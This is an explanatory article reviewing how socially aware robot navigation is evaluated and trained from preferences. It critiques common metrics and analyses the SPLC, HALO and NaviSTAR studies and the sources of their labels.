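To test a robot trained on both objectives, researchers need to measure how well it does its task and how it behaves around people. Francis and colleagues drew on a 2022 symposium of social navigation researchers to name eight principles for judging that behavior: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell where the robot is heading), politeness, respect for social norms, understanding of people's movements, initiative in resolving standoffs, and fit with the context. A computer can measure part of safety by counting collisions. Comfort needs a human judge because it is by definition a human reaction, and politeness often needs one too.

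### What the measures miss

Surveys have found nearly a hundred measures in use, and Francis and colleagues found no convincing way to show that one is better than another. They recommend most of the measures in the table.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal | How the robot behaved on the way |
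| Collisions | Contacts per run, or share of runs with a contact | Near misses, and how hard the contact was |
| Time to goal | Seconds from start to arrival | Failed runs, if the average covers only successful ones |
| Path length | Metres travelled | Speed and waiting, and whether a detour was a courtesy |
| Minimum distance | Closest approach to a person in a run | Speed, direction, how long the robot stayed close, and who made room |
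| Intrusions | Share of the run spent within a set distance of a person, such as 0.5 m | Any difference between distances on the same side of the limit |
| Minimum time to collision | Shortest time to contact if everyone kept moving in a straight line | Close passes on parallel lines |
| Near-collisions | Number of times a safety system takes over | Anything too mild to trigger the system |
| Questionnaire ratings | People's scores for comfort, safety or naturalness | Which moment caused the score |

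Some measures of efficiency penalise a robot for taking a longer route out of consideration for people. Success weighted by path length, a standard score in robot navigation, multiplies success (0 or 1) by the shortest possible path length divided by the actual one. If the delivery robot drives at a constant speed, route A takes 8 steps and scores 1, while route C, the considerate detour, takes 20 steps and scores 0.4.

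A measure of how the robot behaves around people can also improve when nothing changes for them. For example, if the robot spends one of the eight steps on route A within 0.5 m of someone, its intrusion share is 12.5%. If it then takes eight extra steps to reach the door, the share falls to 6.25%, even though it passed the person in the same way.

Minimum distance has a different problem, because people also move out of the robot's way. Participants in the symposium described robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to avoid the robots. Aggregated time, another measure on the list, is how long a group takes until everyone has reached their goals. If the group includes the person in the corridor, this measure can show when a robot saves two seconds by making that person stop.

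Francis and colleagues call ratings from people who directly experience the robot the gold standard. Such ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce, and frequent questions disturb the encounter under study. Ratings also depend on who gives them. According to symposium participants, newcomers forgave the fewest errors, robot researchers forgave more, and the staff who ran the robots every day forgave the most. Many university studies recruit students who already know robots. The field also has no agreed questionnaire, so comfort scores from different laboratories may not be comparable.

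They advise researchers to filter out bad policies in simulation using computed measures, then have people evaluate the remaining policies with a validated survey. They also ask researchers to publish the distribution of results, since one dangerous pass may not show up in an average.

### SPLC: a program that judges the clips

In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced the human judges with a program. Their reasons were that human labeling takes a lot of work and that annotators' subjectivity distorts the learned reward, particularly when pedestrians move unpredictably.

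The program compares two 15-step clips of a robot in a crowd. Each clip's label is the target probability of choosing that clip under the fitted reward.

1. If only one clip contains a collision, that clip gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.9.
2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot moved further towards its goal gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If the progress is exactly equal, both get 0.5.
3. The program adjusts the labels from step 2 for risky proximity. It subtracts α from the first clip's label and adds it to the second's:

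α = 0.1 · tanh[ (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ_max − μ_min) ]

μ₁ and μ₂ measure how often the robot was in a pedestrian's danger zone in each clip, and μ_max and μ_min are the highest and lowest values in the dataset. The fraction can't exceed 1, and tanh(1) is 0.76, so α is at most 0.076.

A label of 0.7 can therefore fall to 0.62 or rise to 0.78, but it stays above 0.5, so proximity can weaken the preference for faster progress but not reverse it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, avoiding a collision corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, and faster progress to a gap of between 0.5 and 1.2, depending on proximity. If the delivery robot's clip from route A ends even a centimetre nearer the door than its clip from route B, the program labels route A's clip as better, despite the pass at 0.4 m. But the preference returns in the corridor example imply that 88% of people would choose route B's clip.

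Chen and colleagues used this rule to label 2,000 pairs of clips from 500,000 recorded steps of simulated driving. Six simulated pedestrians walked within a circle of 4 m radius, and each got a new random destination after reaching the last one. The recorded driving was middling, with a success rate of 76.2% and collisions in 23.6% of runs. A neural network learned a reward from the labels. Three offline reinforcement learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) then trained policies on the same recordings, without further driving.

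For comparison, the team trained each algorithm with a hand-written reward, with a reward learned from human labels, and with a preference-based reward designed to tolerate wrong labels. They tested each policy in 500 simulated cases.

| Reward | IQL: success | IQL: time | CQL: success | CQL: time | TD3BC: success | TD3BC: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.4% | 11.95 s | 36.4% | 11.05 s | 82.4% | 13.70 s |
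| Human labels | 93.2% | 11.10 s | 82.6% | 10.86 s | 62.2% | 16.74 s |
| Tolerant of wrong labels | 92.2% | 11.06 s | 86.2% | 10.75 s | 79.0% | 14.63 s |
| SPLC | 94.6% | 11.37 s | 95.4% | 11.18 s | 90.6% | 11.90 s |

SPLC had the highest success rate with every algorithm. With IQL, it beat the hand-written reward by only six cases out of 500, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences with CQL are much too large to be due to chance, although the paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs.

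Chen and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that SPLC improved every measure with IQL and TD3BC. With IQL, both of the other preference-based rewards produced faster robots. With TD3BC, the policy trained on human labels collided slightly less often than SPLC's (7.0% against 7.4%), though it ran out of time in 30.8% of cases. The reported times also seem to average only the successful runs, as the team's figures for the recordings do. That would explain why the hand-written reward with CQL looks faster than SPLC despite collisions in 63.6% of cases.

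#### The test and the labels share their criteria

The test scores each robot on arrival, collisions and time. The labelling program ranks clips by collisions and progress, so SPLC's reward is based on nearly the same criteria as its test score. The human annotators may have used other criteria. If they preferred wide passes that slowed the robot down, a robot trained on their labels would score worse on time. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rates of the human-labelled reward to the annotators' subjectivity, but the annotators could also have valued something the test doesn't measure.

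The results don't include minimum distances or how often the robot entered a danger zone, although the labelling program already detects such entries. The claim that SPLC makes a robot more socially compliant rests on plots of example runs, in which robots using SPLC chose emptier routes and turned away earlier.

The comparison with the hand-written reward is fairer, since engineers write such rewards to make a robot arrive without a collision. SPLC's success rate was 1, 59 and 8 percentage points higher with the three algorithms. This is good evidence that ranking clips can be effective for writing a baseline reward, but it doesn't show that SPLC learns what people like. To test that, the team could score the same 12 policies on closest approach, or show their runs to people who took no part in the labelling.

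The team also ran the IQL version on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot that found pedestrians by detecting their legs with a laser scanner. It passed five people and reached its target without a collision. Chen and colleagues report no success rates, distances or ratings from these trials and plan more systematic ones.

### HALO: yes-or-no questions about camera views

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) kept the human judges but showed them what the robot's camera saw. About 107,000 frames came from recordings of people steering robots by remote control around a university campus. The team added about 33,000 frames from a legged robot. Most of these new recordings stop shortly before a collision or other unsafe behaviour, because the campus recordings showed almost only good driving.

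Annotators answered five questions about a frame: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly. They could carry their answers forward until the scene changed, so they made well under 140,000 separate judgements. The paper does not report the exact number of judgements or the number of annotators.

A program converts the answers into a ranking of 25 possible commands, made from five speeds and five rates of turning. The operator's command comes first, and other commands score lower the more they differ from it. When an answer favours one direction, the program gives that direction at least 95% of the probability. When an annotator reports danger, the program replaces the operator's command, typically with a slower one that turns sharply.

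The reward network learns from these rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Each option has a strength, and its chance of ranking first is its strength divided by the total for all options. Each later place is filled the same way from the options that remain. One ranking of 25 commands replaces 300 pairwise comparisons.

The learned reward depends only on the image and the command, so it contains no information about the robot's destination. Seneviratne and colleagues add that by hand:

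r = −(0.2 · distance to goal + heading error) + 0.2 · r_HALO

The combined reward is a weighted sum of a baseline reward and a preference reward, with a preference weight of 0.2. The learned preference reward replaces a penalty for being close to obstacles. The hand-written reward used for comparison keeps that penalty, which uses lidar (laser distance measurements), and adds a penalty for abrupt changes of command.

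The team tested the policies on a Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot, running each method ten times in each of three places with pedestrians. The table shows in how many runs the robot reached its goal without a collision. The policies in the first two rows were trained with IQL.

| Method | Outdoor crossing | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, with lidar | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 30 |
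| HALO's reward | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 of 30 |
| Classical planner, with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 of 30 |
| Classical planner with HALO's reward | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 of 30 |

The policy trained on HALO's reward did far better than the one trained on the hand-written reward, but the comparison changed both the source of the reward and the sensor, and lidar fails to detect glass walls. HALO's reward helped the classical planner only in the glass hallway and led to a few more failed runs elsewhere. The learning algorithm also mattered, since the policy trained on HALO's reward with TD3-BC instead of IQL succeeded in only 9 of 30 runs. The paper's headline gain of 33.3% in success rate is the difference between eight successes for HALO and six for a rival camera-based method at the outdoor crossing.

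To assess how the robot drove, the team measured how far it strayed from a human operator's path. They used the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two paths when both are traced from start to finish at whatever pace keeps them closest together. A lower value means a closer match. In low light, the classical planner with HALO's reward gave pedestrians plenty of room and had a Fréchet distance of 1.57 m. The policy trained on HALO's reward passed closer to pedestrians but had a distance of 0.76 m, and the plain planner, which drove directly to the goal, had the lowest at 0.68 m. Part of the difference may come from three failed runs by the classical planner with HALO's reward, which are included in its average. Even so, a robot can match an operator's path more closely while leaving people less room.

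Failed runs also distort average path length. In the low-light test, the policy with the shortest average path, 0.21 times as long as the operator's, never reached the goal.

One reported fault is that the robot, whose camera has a narrow view, sometimes steers around an obstacle and then turns back into it once the obstacle is out of sight. In a corridor, a delivery robot with this fault could cut in front of a person it had just passed.

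### NaviSTAR: ratings from people near the robot

An earlier system, *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), did ask the people around the robot for their opinion. It learned its entire reward from human choices, without a baseline reward. More than ten supervisors made 5,000 choices between clips. The policy network represents how the pedestrians and the robot influence one another over time. In the simulator, the pedestrians couldn't see the robot, so it couldn't rely on them to make room.

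Eight participants then tested four policies on a real robot. Without knowing which policy controlled it, they rated each one from 1 to 5 for comfort and for naturalness. The team added the two ratings and multiplied by 10, giving a scale from 20 to 100.

| | Reward learned from people's choices | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| New network | 93 | 86 |
| Older network | 89 | 80 |

Compared with hand-written rewards, the learned reward raised the score by 7 points with the new network and by 9 with the older one, while switching from the older network to the new one added 4 to 6 points. Learning the reward from people's choices therefore seems to have helped more than changing the network, although the policies with hand-written rewards also used a different learning algorithm. A difference of 7 points is about a third of a point on each five-point scale, and with eight participants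 and no significance test, it could be due to chance. The participants followed the same prescribed behaviour in every test, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out much of what people do when a robot surprises them.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a social score for 500 simulated cases from travel time, time spent within 0.45 m of a pedestrian, and failures. In a crowd of ten, the new network with the hand-written reward scored 99.2 and the older network with the learned reward scored 95.7. The eight participants reversed this order, giving the first policy 86 and the second 89. A three-point difference among eight people is weak evidence, but we can't assume that the computed score can replace people's ratings.

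### Programs, remote viewers and people on the spot

A program can give thousands of consistent answers with almost no effort, but only about things its programmers thought to include. It could replace people in the Spot-Follow test of Marta and colleagues, where a single coordinate shows whether the robot is on the requested side of a person. Coordinates can't be used to determine whether the robot passed someone politely.

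Remote viewers can object to behaviour that nobody wrote down, but they don't feel the robot approach. A virtual reality headset can give them some sense of this without the physical risk. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), people used a handheld controller to draw on the virtual floor the route they wanted the robot to take. They strongly favoured a robot with personalised behaviour, even if its trips might take longer.

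People who meet the robot in person give the most relevant answers, but they also give the fewest. Each comparison requires two passes, so the 5,000 comparisons in NaviSTAR would require 10,000 passes. Participants in the Eindhoven corridor experiment each experienced 36 passes, and at that rate 10,000 passes would require about 280 people. The robot would also be unsafe to meet early in training.

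The table lists the studies of mobile robots for which both the source of the labels and the setting are known.

| Study | Who gave the labels | How many | Real people near the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (SPLC) | A program | 2,000 | Yes |
| Marta and colleagues (Spot-Follow) | A program | 100 | Yes |
| Marta and colleagues (2023 paper) | People in a user study | Not given in the abstract | No |
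| Holk and colleagues (PREDILECT) | 40 online workers | 800 | No |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | 31 people with a headset and a screen | 2,325 | No |
| Dance and Choi | 5 people | 100 | No |
| Nayak and colleagues | Human annotators | 350 | No |
| Seneviratne and colleagues (HALO) | Annotators of camera views | About 140,000 frames, with repeated answers | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (NaviSTAR) | More than 10 supervisors | 5,000 | Yes |
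| Sethuraman and colleagues | Nobody; requests in words set the weights | None | Yes |

Real people were near the robot in five of the ten studies. Two of those five used training labels from a program, two used labels that people gave from recordings or simulated clips, and one used no labels. So no robot in the ten studies learned from the judgement of someone it had just passed. The closest data are the 775 answers that de Heuvel and colleagues collected in the headset, from the viewpoint of a simulated person.

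In the Eindhoven experiment and in Song and colleagues' tests of a delivery robot's speed, people rated a robot that had physically passed or approached them, but those teams were measuring comfort and didn't train a policy. NaviSTAR's eight participants rated the robot only after its training ended.

This separation probably affects some preferences more than others. A viewer can see from a recording that a robot took a long way round, but has to imagine how close it felt. People in de Heuvel and colleagues' headset study preferred wider curves, which suggests that robots trained on recordings may pass people too closely. A team could check this by asking the same people to rate a few dozen passes, first in the corridor and then on video.
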